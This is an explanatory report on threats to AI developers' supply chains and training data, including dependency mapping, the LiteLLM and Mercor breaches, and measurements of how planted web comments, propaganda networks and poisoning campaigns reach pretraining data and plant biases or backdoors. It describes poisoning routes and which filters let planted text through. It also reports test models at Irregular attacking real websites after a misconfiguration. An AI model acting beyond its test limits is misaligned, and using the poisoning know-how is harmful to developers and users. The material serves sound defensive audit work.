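In April, hundreds of accounts send a flood of ordinary requests to the developer's *inference cluster*, the group of machines that runs the model for users. The developer rents extra machines, but the cluster still runs out of capacity. Customers wait or get errors, and the month's computing bill doubles.

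In May, anonymous accounts post forged screenshots as proof that hackers have stolen customers' conversations. Nobody has broken in, but two large customers suspend their contracts.

| Scheme | Planted web text | Exhausted inference cluster | False breach rumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Data poisoning (NISTAML.013), under availability | Availability, but no specific index entry for generative AI | No entry |
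| MITRE ATLAS | Poison Training Data (AML.T0020), then Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000) | Excessive Queries (AML.T0034.000) and Denial of AI Service (AML.T0029) | Reputational Harm (AML.T0048.001), a poor fit |
| OWASP 2026 | Data and model poisoning | Unbounded consumption | No entry |
| Cisco | Training Data Poisoning (AITech-6.1) or Corrupted Third-Party Data (AISubtech-7.3.1) | Model Denial of Service (AISubtech-13.1.3) and Service Misuse for Cost Inflation (AISubtech-13.2.1) | No entry |

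Every scheme has a place for the planted text, but the records would be hard to compare. Under Cisco's framework, one analyst might choose the objective "Feedback Loop Manipulation", which contains training data poisoning, while another might choose "Sabotage / Integrity Degradation", which contains corrupted third-party data. In NIST's taxonomy, the category depends on what the text did to the model. If it had created a backdoor, the incident would belong under integrity. The code NISTAML.013 appears under both availability and integrity, so a useful record needs the heading as well as the code. The engineers might not have known which heading to use in March, before they had finished their investigation.

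There is less disagreement about the flooded cluster, although NIST's taxonomy and OWASP's list each give only a broad category. MITRE's ATLAS separates the method from its consequences a little better. Its *Excessive Queries* entry describes a flood of otherwise normal requests that raises costs and may slow the service, while *Denial of AI Service* covers the attempt to degrade or shut it down. An analyst would need both entries to describe fully what happened in April.

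None of the four schemes has a proper entry for the rumour. An auditor who checked this developer against all four could find no gaps and still miss the incident that made two customers leave.

### A rule for combining them

A developer should classify the attacker's actions using ATLAS, record the harm separately, and write its own entry when no ATLAS entry fits. ATLAS is the best base because it comes closest to covering all three kinds of harm and is updated most often. Updates can change definitions, so each record should include the ATLAS version.

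The five parts of competitive position, from model quality to users' willingness to rely on the product, are enough to classify the harm. The planted text is recorded as "Poison Training Data" and "Poison AI Model", with harm to model quality. The flood is recorded as "Excessive Queries" and "Denial of AI Service", with harm to cost and reliability. The rumour needs a local entry, perhaps "false public claim, no access to systems", with harm to users' willingness to rely on the product. If the cause is still unknown, the developer can leave the method blank and record the harm straight away.

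The other schemes are more useful as checklists. Cisco's supply chain list suits a team about to download a model or software package, and OWASP's ten risks suit people who build applications and have little time for security. NIST's taxonomy is best for careful definitions of poisoning and the research behind them. Someone assessing another organisation should ask to see its local entries first, because an organisation with none probably hasn't considered false rumours.

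## Mapping dependencies and finding single points of failure

Alongside a threat taxonomy, a developer needs an inventory of its components, suppliers and accounts. It can draw this inventory as a *dependency graph*, in which each item is a point and an arrow from one point to another means that the first needs the second.

Even the software part of such a graph is large. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) chose 48 open-source projects that together cover everything from collecting data to answering users. The projects declared 4,664 direct dependencies, and following those packages' own dependencies led to 11,508. For every line of code in the 48 projects, nearly four more came from indirect dependencies. These counts leave out the indirect dependencies of projects written in C and C++, and anything that package managers don't record, such as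 graphics drivers. However, few developers would run all 48 projects.

### Drawing the graph

1. List every component, supplier and account. Cesarano and Monperrus divide AI software into four layers, which make good headings: data acquisition, training, inference (running the model and the software around it), and a shared layer underneath, with operating systems, build tools and monitoring. Invoices reveal most paid suppliers but not Common Crawl or a free software library. Sign-in records reveal accounts that everyone has forgotten. If only one or two people can do something essential, they belong on the list too.
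2. Draw which needs which. For each item, ask what would stop it working and, separately, what could make it dishonest. A training run stops without electricity, but carries on happily with a tampered quality filter. Note whether an item needs everything its arrows point to or any one of them.
3. Follow suppliers' own suppliers. Ask each important supplier what it relies on, and continue until the answers run out or lead to something already on the graph. Where a supplier won't answer, write "unknown", because a blank looks like "none".
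4. Mark which items have a replacement, and how long it would take to get that replacement working. An item is a single point of failure in practice if this takes longer than the developer can manage without it. A developer might do without a supplier of expert-written training data for a month, but without its customers' login service for only a few minutes.
5. Find the smallest sets of items whose loss would stop training, serving or trusted communication, which means the developer's ability to tell users something and have them believe the message is genuine.

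### Smallest failure sets

Engineers who analyse accidents in aircraft and nuclear plants call a set of dependencies a *minimal cut set* if the function fails when all of them fail, but not when only some of them do. A minimal cut set with one member is a single point of failure.

Suppose a developer runs its model in two cloud regions, A and B, which are groups of data centers in different places. Either region can carry the whole load. Customers sign in through an outside login service, L. Serving fails if L fails or if A and B both fail, so the smallest sets of components that can cause an outage are {L} and {A, B}.

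Then the login company mentions that all its own servers are in region A. The login service now stops if its own software fails or if region A does, so the developer replaces L with (L or A):

serving fails = (L or A) or (A and B) = L or A

The smallest sets are now {L} and {A}. The pair {A, B} is no longer one of them because it contains {A}. Region B is in neither set, so the developer is paying for a spare that cannot keep the service running. This change comes from one extra arrow, which the developer could only have found by asking its supplier.

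The same developer tells customers about problems through a status page, hosted in region A, and through an email provider, E. Staff sign in to both through one system, S. The smallest sets of failures that would cut off trusted communication are {S} and {A, E}. An attacker who took down region A would stop both the service and the status page where customers look for an explanation.

The same method works for larger graphs. The analyst starts with the function, repeatedly replaces each item with what it depends on, then discards any set that contains a smaller one. A computer can also mark items as lost and check whether the function still works. With 100 items, there are only 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples to try. There are too many sets of ten to test this way, but an attacker would also struggle to disable ten items at once.

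Spare capacity helps with outages but can make tampering easier. A service that runs in two regions stops only if both fail, but an attacker who controls either one can send altered answers to the customers it serves. A second supplier of training data protects against delays but adds another company that could pass on poisoned material. A developer therefore needs to work out both the smallest sets of components whose loss would disrupt the system and the smallest sets whose corruption would compromise it.

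### One shared component

Reliability figures show how much a shared component matters. Suppose that the login company moves its servers out of region A, and that each region works 99.9% of the time. If the regions fail independently, the chance that both are down at a given moment is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, so at least one is available 99.9999% of the time. But every customer also needs the login service, which works 99.95% of the time:

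0.9995 × 0.999999 = 0.999499, or about 99.95%

That is about 4.4 hours of outage a year. Region failures alone would cause only 32 seconds. Adding a third region would save about half a minute a year, while adding a second login service, equally reliable and fully independent, would cut the total to about 39 seconds. The one-in-a-million figure is optimistic because regions run by one cloud company often share some control software.

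### When an adversary chooses what fails

Those percentages are based on accidents, but an attacker chooses his targets deliberately. Suppose a developer has two single points of failure. Its login service is down 0.05% of the time, and the account it uses to publish software is unavailable 0.001% of the time. The login service accounts for about 98% of the expected outages, so the developer spends its whole budget on making that service more reliable. An attacker estimates that he has a 2% chance of breaking into the login company and a 30% chance of tricking an engineer into giving up the publishing account, so he targets the account, which that spending did nothing to protect.

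The total risk from accidents is roughly the sum of each smallest set's chance of failing, but the risk from an attacker depends mostly on the set that is easiest to attack among those that would do the damage he wants. Once the developer has protected that set, the attacker can move on to the next easiest, so the developer has to look for the weakest set again after every repair.

Multiplying failure probabilities is also misleading when one action can disable several components. Two regions might have a one-in-a-million chance of failing together by accident, but if one administrator's account can shut down both, an attacker needs only that account. The graph should show the account as a dependency of both regions. An attacker can also choose when to cause an outage, and an hour's outage does more harm on the day of a product launch than on an ordinary Sunday, though both count equally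 in an annual average.

Nobody can estimate an attacker's chances very well, and the 2% and 30% above are invented. It is usually more honest to rank the sets by how many separate break-ins each would take and who already has access. Outage records are still the right way to estimate the risk of ordinary accidents.

### Bills of materials and their limits

A *software bill of materials* is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, with their versions and suppliers. When a component turns out to be faulty or malicious, the software's users can search the list to see whether they have it.

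An incident in May 2026 shows the value of knowing this in advance. Attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 software packages, including one from the French AI developer Mistral. LiteLLM, an open-source library that lets applications send requests to many AI services, connects to Mistral's models. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) could tell users they were safe from the attack because the library contacts Mistral directly and never loads the package.

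The US government's baseline for listing software components is *The Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials* (2021), from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration. Its seven basic fields are the supplier, the component's name, its version, any other identifiers, its relationship to other components, who compiled the list, and when. The list should also distinguish components with no further dependencies from those whose dependencies are unknown. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published a draft revision in August 2025 that would add several items, including a digital fingerprint of each component.

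The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, makes the lists compulsory for most software products, but they need only cover top-level dependencies. A manufacturer that did the minimum would stop before the third step of the procedure above. The Act also generally excludes services that run entirely on the provider's machines, and people use many AI models this way.

An *AI bill of materials* adds models and datasets to a software bill of materials. The two main formats for software lists, SPDX and CycloneDX, have fields for them, and a G7 cybersecurity group set out a common vision for AI bills of materials in 2025. Filling in these lists is difficult. In *Securing the AI Agent*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note that mainstream catalogues lack entries for much AI software, so scanning tools don't recognize it. Many projects also number their versions irregularly, and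 a tool that expects ordinary version numbers can wrongly report a vulnerable copy as safe.

Cesarano and Monperrus raise a more basic objection. AI bills of materials, like the information sheets that developers publish with models and datasets, describe single items without connecting them into a graph. They identify four properties that current AI systems lack, and each lack makes the graph harder to draw or to trust:

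- *Verifiability* is the ability to check that an item is what its producer claims. Two runs of the same training procedure give slightly different weights, so nobody can repeat a run and compare the files. A fingerprint shows that a model file hasn't changed since its release, but an attacker who tampered with the training run would also have released a file with a valid fingerprint.
- *Versioning* means fixing a combination of parts that work together. An index for searching documents works only with the model that built it, but no software enforces the match. Outside providers can also change a model without notice. On one benchmark, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months.
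- *Observability* means being able to notice a change in behavior and find its cause. Suppose that answers get worse during two weeks in which a team rebuilt its search index, tightened a safety filter and edited the model's standing instructions. The service stays fast and reports no errors, so the team may not notice until users complain, and then cannot tell which change to blame.
- *Traceability* means being able to list everything that went into an item and everything made from it. In December 2023, researchers found over a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train image generators. They recommended withdrawing models trained on it, but no software linked the dataset to those models.

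As a partial remedy, Cesarano and Monperrus propose a record that fixes the exact version of every component a team tested together. A developer could keep such a record for its own components today, but still couldn't make an outside provider keep serving an old model.

Even a complete bill of materials would describe only the product, and a developer depends on much that is outside it. A bill might name Common Crawl as a data source, but it won't show who controlled each web page on the day of the crawl. It has no natural place to list an engineer who holds the only password to a system, or a company that tests the model before release. Two suppliers' bills usually won't show that both rent machines from the same company. Two incidents in 2026 involved dependencies like these.

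### LiteLLM and Mercor

In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, designed to steal passwords and access keys from any machine that installed them, on PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them. LiteLLM believed the attack began in Trivy, a security scanner it used to check its own code before release.

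Some victims had LiteLLM only because another package they used depended on it and accepted the newest version. LiteLLM's official container image (a ready-to-run copy of its software) was unaffected because it specified an exact version of every component. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that credentials may have leaked from more than 2,500 organisations.

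One victim was Mercor, a company that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), which it sent to affected experts in June, states that an intruder had access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded data. A hacking group claimed to have taken up to four terabytes, including source code, but Mercor did not confirm this to Nolan.

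To anticipate this attack, Meta would have needed a dependency graph linking it to Mercor, Mercor to LiteLLM, and LiteLLM to Trivy. The last link is particularly easy to miss because a bill of materials for LiteLLM would ordinarily list what is inside the package, and Trivy was only a tool in its build process. Mercor apparently still had the two confused three months after the attack, since its notice calls LiteLLM a "widely used code scanning tool", a description that fits Trivy much better.

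The intruder stole data, and Mercor's statements don't mention any alteration of training material. The theft still disrupted the supply of data. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI and Anthropic investigated, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta later ended the relationship. Mercor (2026) gives a more favorable account, saying that the effect on customer information was "very limited" and that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it. Both accounts can be true only if Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab, or if Meta resumed working with Mercor.

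LiteLLM was compromised for a second time in October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the compromise to a master key that the company accidentally made public in May. Staff quickly noticed and removed the file containing it, but they never cancelled the key. The key gave access to an experimental internal tool, which held an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's entire GitHub organisation. With that token, the attacker could change any of the organisation's code.

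LiteLLM normally required two approvals for a release, one of them from a special account locked to a device in its office. It had relaxed this rule the same week to release fixes faster. But Wang acknowledges that the attacker could have removed the rule anyway, since the stolen token carried the owner's powers. A dependency graph would have shown that both approvals depended on the owner's account. An ordinary inventory could easily have omitted that account, because the route to it ran through an experiment.

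*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports, citing the security company Wiz, that the malicious version stayed on PyPI for about two hours and that users downloaded it about 49,000 times in that period. Someone was trying out stolen cloud logins within about four and a half hours of its release. Wang adds that removing the infected container images took almost an hour longer than freezing the PyPI release, because it was six in the morning and colleagues had to wake the people who had access. The response therefore depended on those people as well.

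### One testing company, four developers

Irregular, an Israeli startup, tests how well unreleased models can break into computer systems. In 2026, some of the models it was testing broke into real systems. OpenAI (2026) explains that Irregular had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the test environment connected. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real web address, and an OpenAI model attacked the real site.

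Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents within about two weeks of one another in July and August, and Google followed on 18 September. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Irregular then confirmed that all the breaches came from the same issue, and said it had informed the developers in late July. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) argues that the incidents were largely a problem with one supplier, although they had looked like four companies losing control of four models. That seems right about the cause, but the models did carry out the breaches.

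Outsiders could not tell how far the problem extended. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular declined in August to say whether it had affected other clients. Google's name became public six weeks later. Each developer's own dependency graph would have shown a single arrow to a testing company, and only someone who could compare the graphs would have seen that the developers shared a supplier. An auditor or regulator with access to several developers is better placed to find such a supplier than any one developer.

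Irregular would also be hard to replace. Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor în care modele AI ale*, a Romanian report based on CNBC's coverage, puts the company's staff at about 35 and quotes an AI executive who names METR and Apollo Research among the few organisations with similar skills. One developer might be able to move its tests to one of these fairly quickly, but if four large developers tried in the same week, most would have to wait. The replacement time on a graph is therefore too short if it is estimated for one customer switching alone.

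This was an accident, but a shared testing company would be an attractive target. Someone who controlled it might falsify the results that several developers use to decide whether a model is ready, or delay several releases at once.

After an incident, each customer also has to find out which of its own tests the fault affected. Anthropic went through more than 141,000 test runs to find three cases, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. The commentary suggests that buyers ask before signing whether a tester that discovers a configuration mistake three months later can tell which customers' runs it affected. Irregular has since described extra work on documenting its test setups. A developer could ask its data suppliers and cloud companies the same question, and ask each of them to list its own critical suppliers and commit to reporting changes.

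## Estimating how much planted web text reaches the training data

A dependency graph can show that a model relies on Common Crawl, but not how much of the crawl an outsider could have tampered with. Most early poisoning researchers skipped this question and studied what happens once an attacker has put bad examples into the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an attacker could get them there.

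Some image datasets were only lists of web addresses with captions. Images are expensive to store and legally awkward to share, so everyone who used such a dataset downloaded the images themselves. If a website's domain name lapsed, somebody else could buy it and put up different images, and the list would still point to them. In 2023, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million images, for $60. Carlini and colleagues bought some lapsed domains, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. In a private simulation, they replaced 1,000 of the images and made a model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. They also looked for signs that anyone had carried out this attack and found none.

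The second way involved the copies of the whole encyclopedia that Wikipedia publishes on a regular schedule, which developers train on. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but a bad edit stays in a copy for good if the copy is made before they undo it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get bad edits to 6.5% of English articles into a copy, assuming Wikipedia didn't limit or ban the accounts involved, though it probably would. Of the 35 other languages they examined, 22 were more exposed than English.

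Some of this has been fixed. Six datasets now come with a digital fingerprint of each image, and the most popular download tool can check it. But a strict check discards many harmless images, because even resizing an image changes its fingerprint. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched the originals. Three datasets released after the first warning had no fingerprints. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested holding each copy back for a day and adding trusted moderators' corrections, which they thought would cut the surviving vandalism to a fifth. They told Wikipedia about the problem but do not report any change as a result.

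These two routes matter less for a language model like Olmo 3. Common Crawl stores the text of each page, so a later owner of the domain can't change the stored copy, and Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, Olmo 3's pretraining dataset. Most of the remaining documents come from the open web. Carlini and colleagues had no comparable fix for these, because nobody has a clean copy of the web to check them against.

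### From a comment box to the training data

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied text that outsiders can add to other people's pages, mainly comments. Their method, HALFLIFE, estimates the chance that a crawled page ends up in the training data with planted text on it:

P(included) = P(page accepts planted text) × P(text survives extraction) × P(page survives curation)

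Each rate applies only to pages that passed the previous stage. Graf and colleagues took pages that Common Crawl had stored in December 2025, replaced existing comments with questions and answers of about 38 words, and ran the pages through tools that Ai2 had used for Olmo 3. They did not post anything on real websites.

- **Acceptance:** 3.4% of 181,857 pages had comments.
- **Extraction:** the software that turns a page's code into plain text kept 71.9% of the planted comments.
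- **Curation:** 5.5% of those pages survived. Simple rules on length, symbols and repetition kept 28.8%, checks for English kept 40.4% of the rest, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of what remained.

The result is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or about 0.13%

Of a million crawled pages, 34,000 have comments, about 24,400 still contain the planted text after extraction, and about 1,340 reach the training data.

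The planted text had little effect on whether pages passed the filters. Pages with their original comments survived curation 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for altered pages. The filters evaluate whole pages, so one short comment rarely changes the result. Graf and colleagues also had a language model revise the planted text over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but survival did not significantly improve. Attackers therefore seem to gain little from clever wording, and they don't need it.

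Graf and colleagues point out that the 0.13% is larger than Wikipedia's 0.067%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 0.13% is a share of pages crawled and Wikipedia's figure is a share of documents kept after curation. Curation discards most clean pages too. If it keeps 7% of the million pages crawled, the 1,340 planted ones make up about 1.9% of the 70,000 left. This is a worst case, in which an attacker has reached every comment section in the crawl.

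The 3.4% is probably too high because it counts pages with comments, including many where a stranger couldn't post. In a separate count of about 373,000 pages with comment software, only 23% let people post without an account. If only those pages are open to attack, the result falls to about 0.03%. Moderators and spam filters would lower it further, but an attacker who registered accounts would raise it.

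An attacker can also skip pages that have no comments. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to try 100,000 to a million pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training data, which can be enough for a backdoor. But most of those attempts would be on pages where the attacker could not post anything. About 4% (0.719 × 0.055) of the comments that do appear on a page get into the data, so about 6,300 posted comments would yield 250 poisoned documents. A developer should therefore watch those last two rates most closely, and they are also the two it controls.

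### Tightening one filter tenfold

Because the three rates multiply, cutting any one of them to a tenth cuts the result to a tenth. With curation at 0.55%, for example:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.0055 = 0.00013, or about 0.013%

Cutting either rate tenfold reduces the amount of planted text that reaches the training data equally, but the amount of clean text lost is very different. A curation filter that kept a tenth as many pages of every kind would also discard nine-tenths of the clean data, so planted pages would make up the same share of what was left. There would be fewer of them, which helps against backdoors, but few developers would give up that much data. If the extraction software removed comment sections instead, it might lower the 71.9% to about 7% and lose little besides comments. A developer comparing filters needs to measure how much clean text each one removes along with the planted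 text.

### Running the audit

A developer can apply HALFLIFE to its own data with a few additions:

1. List the ways outsiders can put text on pages that the crawl collects, such as comments, forum posts, product reviews and wiki edits. Each needs its own estimate.
2. Take a random sample of crawled pages and count how many accept such text, with and without an account.
3. On private copies, replace some of the outsiders' text with harmless marked text of similar length. Run the copies through the same software as the real data, then delete them so that the test text never enters training.
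4. Count the survivors after every stage. A single figure at the end won't reveal which filter is doing the work.
5. Repeat the test for each main language, and whenever the pipeline changes.

The sample has to be large because, at a rate of 0.13%, 10,000 ordinary pages would yield only about 13 survivors, and chance could easily make that 9 or 18. It is more efficient to estimate the first rate from ordinary pages and the other two from a separate sample of pages with comments. About 400 of 10,000 such pages would survive, which is enough to estimate their survival rate to within about 10% of its true value.

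Another developer's result could be very different from 0.13%. Graf and colleagues tested one pipeline, designed for English, and commercial developers' own crawlers may collect other pages. Graf and colleagues also found that removing duplicate documents made no difference, but a pipeline that removes repeated passages, rather than only whole documents, might catch the same comment posted on thousands of pages.

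### Why advertisements fail

Advertisements are probably not a better route than comments, even though anyone can buy space on thousands of websites at once. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty. A website normally sends a page with a blank space and a small program that fetches the advertisement once the page opens in a browser, but Common Crawl saves the page without running the program.

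Some crawlers do run such programs, so Graf and colleagues reloaded 10,000 pages in a real browser. Most slots now filled, but 76% of them held a separate frame whose contents the browser keeps apart from the rest of the page. Another 5.6% had readable text, but it was all either Google's own suggested links or stray code, and no advertiser had written any of it. These results cover advertisements placed automatically through auctions, but not sponsored articles, which a site's owner approves and publishes as ordinary text.

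### What rewriting removes

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase pages that had already passed the filters.

| Planted material | Share surviving the rewrite |
|---|---|
| Claim that one company is better than another | 65.3% |
| Harmful answer | 70.0% |
| Trigger attached to the harmful answer | 6.7% |
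| Random characters, meant to teach garbled replies | 1.2% |
| Word-for-word repetition of a question | 1.0% |

Rewriting is therefore a fairly good defence against backdoors triggered by an odd string of characters, and against crude attempts to make a model produce nonsense. It works poorly against false statements in fluent English, because a faithful paraphrase keeps their meaning. If a developer rewrote everything, the 0.13% would fall to about 0.09% for planted claims and about 0.009% for triggers.

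### The effect on trained models

Planted text that reaches the training data may still have little effect on the finished model. Graf and colleagues trained models of five sizes on web text from Dolma 3, mixed with passages that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model gave a statement favouring the attacker's company a higher probability than the same statement with the names swapped. Models trained without the passages did so 52% to 55% of the time.

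After pretraining, each model went through *instruction tuning*, the part of post-training in which it imitates example answers. The examples contained no planted text. With planted passages making up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens, the scores rose by these amounts compared with clean models:

| Parameters | Rise after pretraining | Rise after instruction tuning | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
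| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Larger models acquired the bias as readily as smaller ones but lost more of it in tuning. The planted passages in these runs looked like chatbot transcripts, so a filter could easily detect them. When Graf and colleagues removed the labels to make the passages read like ordinary text, the largest model had no measurable bias after tuning.

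This is encouraging, but developers shouldn't rely on it heavily. The test used only 20 unseen questions for each pair of companies, so a difference of two or three points could be due to chance. Olmo 3's larger version has about 25 times as many parameters as the largest model tested, and nobody knows whether the trend continues that far. The runs also measured a preference between companies, so they provide little evidence about whether planted text can make a model worse at mathematics or programming.

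Planting far fewer passages weakened the effect less than one might expect. When planted passages made up 0.001% of tokens, a hundredth of the rate in the table, the largest model's score still rose by 11.2 points after pretraining, compared with 3.0 for the smallest. The largest model was trained on about 20 times as much text as the smallest, so it saw about 20 times as many planted passages, which may explain the difference.

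An attacker could reach roughly these rates by posting comments on web pages. If a planted comment has 50 tokens and an average page has 1,000, planted comments in 1.9% of documents, the worst case, would make up about 0.1% of tokens. To reach 0.001%, the attacker would need to post in only about one in a hundred of those comment sections.

### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected campaign to influence AI models through web text is the Pravda network, a group of websites that only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, in dozens of languages. It had about 150 sites in early 2025, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, found the sites so unpleasant to read that it suspected they were meant for machines. Its researchers called the tactic "LLM grooming",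 after the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

In March 2025, the company NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers to relevant questions. These answers may have come from web search, although people often cite them as evidence of poisoned training data. A chatbot with a search engine can repeat a page it has just found, even if its training data never included that page. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) quotes NewsGuard as saying that the network had infiltrated chatbots' "retrieved data".

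*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed study from October 2025, disputes both the figure and the explanation. Its researchers repeatedly asked four chatbots 13 questions and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, often with a warning. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting answers that mentioned a false claim only to flag it. Nearly all the Pravda citations came in reply to very narrow questions that closely matched the network's own stories. The study attributes these citations to "data voids", topics on which a search finds few reliable pages.

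The criticisms of NewsGuard's method are persuasive, but both explanations can be true, because a propagandist can look for a gap in reliable coverage and fill it on purpose. Lawfare describes disinformation that exploits such gaps, called data voids, by spreading a story through fringe outlets until it fills search results. The chatbots in the study could search the web, so the study can't show what had reached their training data.

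*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a much larger study, suggests that the Pravda network plays a minor role. It covers 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's 2026 election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time, compared with 4.0% for answers in Latvian. Only 1% of those citations were to the Pravda network, and most were to openly Russian state media and institutions. These citations were most common on well-documented topics, which data voids don't easily explain, and they did not increase before the election. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues therefore mainly attribute the citations to how assistants choose sources.

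The American Sunlight Project still considers the problem large. Its paper *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that chatbots give people in the European Union at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine each month. Like HALFLIFE, the paper multiplies a series of estimates, but its inputs are much rougher. For example, the first step uses the number of people who get news from chatbots as a stand-in for monthly visits.

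None of these studies measures how much of the network's text is in any model's training data. A rough calculation suggests that the share is tiny, though the number of documents may not be. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Common Crawl adds 3 to 5 billion pages a month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). If Common Crawl had collected every article once, they would have made up at most about 0.01% of the year's pages. If 5.5% of them then survived curation, as in Graf and colleagues' test, about 200,000 would have remained. The true number could be far lower, because so much of the network's text is copied that removing duplicates should eliminate many of its articles.

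At least one developer, the Latvian company Tilde, blocked the network's domains when it prepared the training data for its TildeOpen model. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the remaining Russian text included propaganda, so the company also removed whole topics, which made up about 5% of the Russian documents. In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) labelled propaganda in search results by hand. Blocking known sites missed most of this propaganda too, because mainstream websites also carried it.

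### State media

The evidence for influence through training data is stronger for ordinary state media. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset, with news articles that the Chinese government had scripted or selected. They found long matching passages in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matching documents were on known government or news sites. The rest had spread to other sites, so blocking the known ones wouldn't remove them.

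Commercial models could complete between 3% and almost 10% of phrases typical of this material, so they had probably trained on it. Waight and colleagues then gave an open model, Llama 2, extra training on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, it answered questions about China's government more favourably than the original model nearly 80% of the time. They believe the influence on commercial models has so far been unintentional, but it still shows that a government can change a foreign developer's model by publishing a great deal of free text.

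Small languages are the most exposed. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* that state media, including independent public broadcasters, supplied 0.19% of English pages in a widely used web dataset in 2025. In the multilingual version of the dataset, state media supplied 7.8% of Belarusian pages and 17.8% of Uyghur pages. Government-controlled outlets' share of the English state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The jump at the end of that period came mostly from independent outlets blocking AI crawlers. Publishers have good reasons to block crawlers, but doing so leaves a larger share of the news in training data to governments that want their text copied.

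### Text published to spoil models

Opponents of AI have begun openly planting text for AI crawlers to collect, as the Pravda network may be doing covertly. Poison Fountain, which started in January 2026, asks website owners to add links that lead crawlers to corrupted data, according to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*. Futurism reports a source's claim that Poison Fountain's members work for major American AI companies. If so, they may know which filters the corrupted data has to pass.

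HALFLIFE gives a way to judge such a project if the first rate is taken as the share of crawled pages that lead a crawler to the poison. If one page in 100,000 does so, and each leads to one corrupted page, a crawl of 4 billion pages would collect 40,000 corrupted pages, and about 2,200 would survive curation at the 5.5% rate. But because the project is public, developers can follow the same links, study what they find and remove anything similar.

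A Reddit group called r/poison, also created in January, had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026). Its members post false stories written as personal experience, a kind of text that developers value as training data. Its best-known success was a DuckDuckGo AI search summary that falsely reported that Donald Trump had died of rabies. As with the Pravda network, this is evidence that planted text can reach search results, but it doesn't show whether any model learned from that text.

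Other opponents try to waste a crawler's time with a *tarpit*, a website that generates endless linked pages so that the crawler never finishes. *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers* (2025) reports a claim by the creator of one tarpit, Nepenthes, that it had trapped every major crawler except OpenAI's. It also cites a Microsoft manager's finding that all the leading AI companies had developed countermeasures to poisoning. A developer can test its own countermeasures by putting tarpit pages through the same audit as comments, and should also measure how much crawling time the pages use up.

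## Judging what poisoned data does to a model

An attacker may need only a few hundred poisoned documents to plant a backdoor, however large the training set is. Making a model worse for everyone requires corrupting a noticeable share of the data, so the amount of poisoned text needed grows with the training set.

### A backdoor from 250 documents

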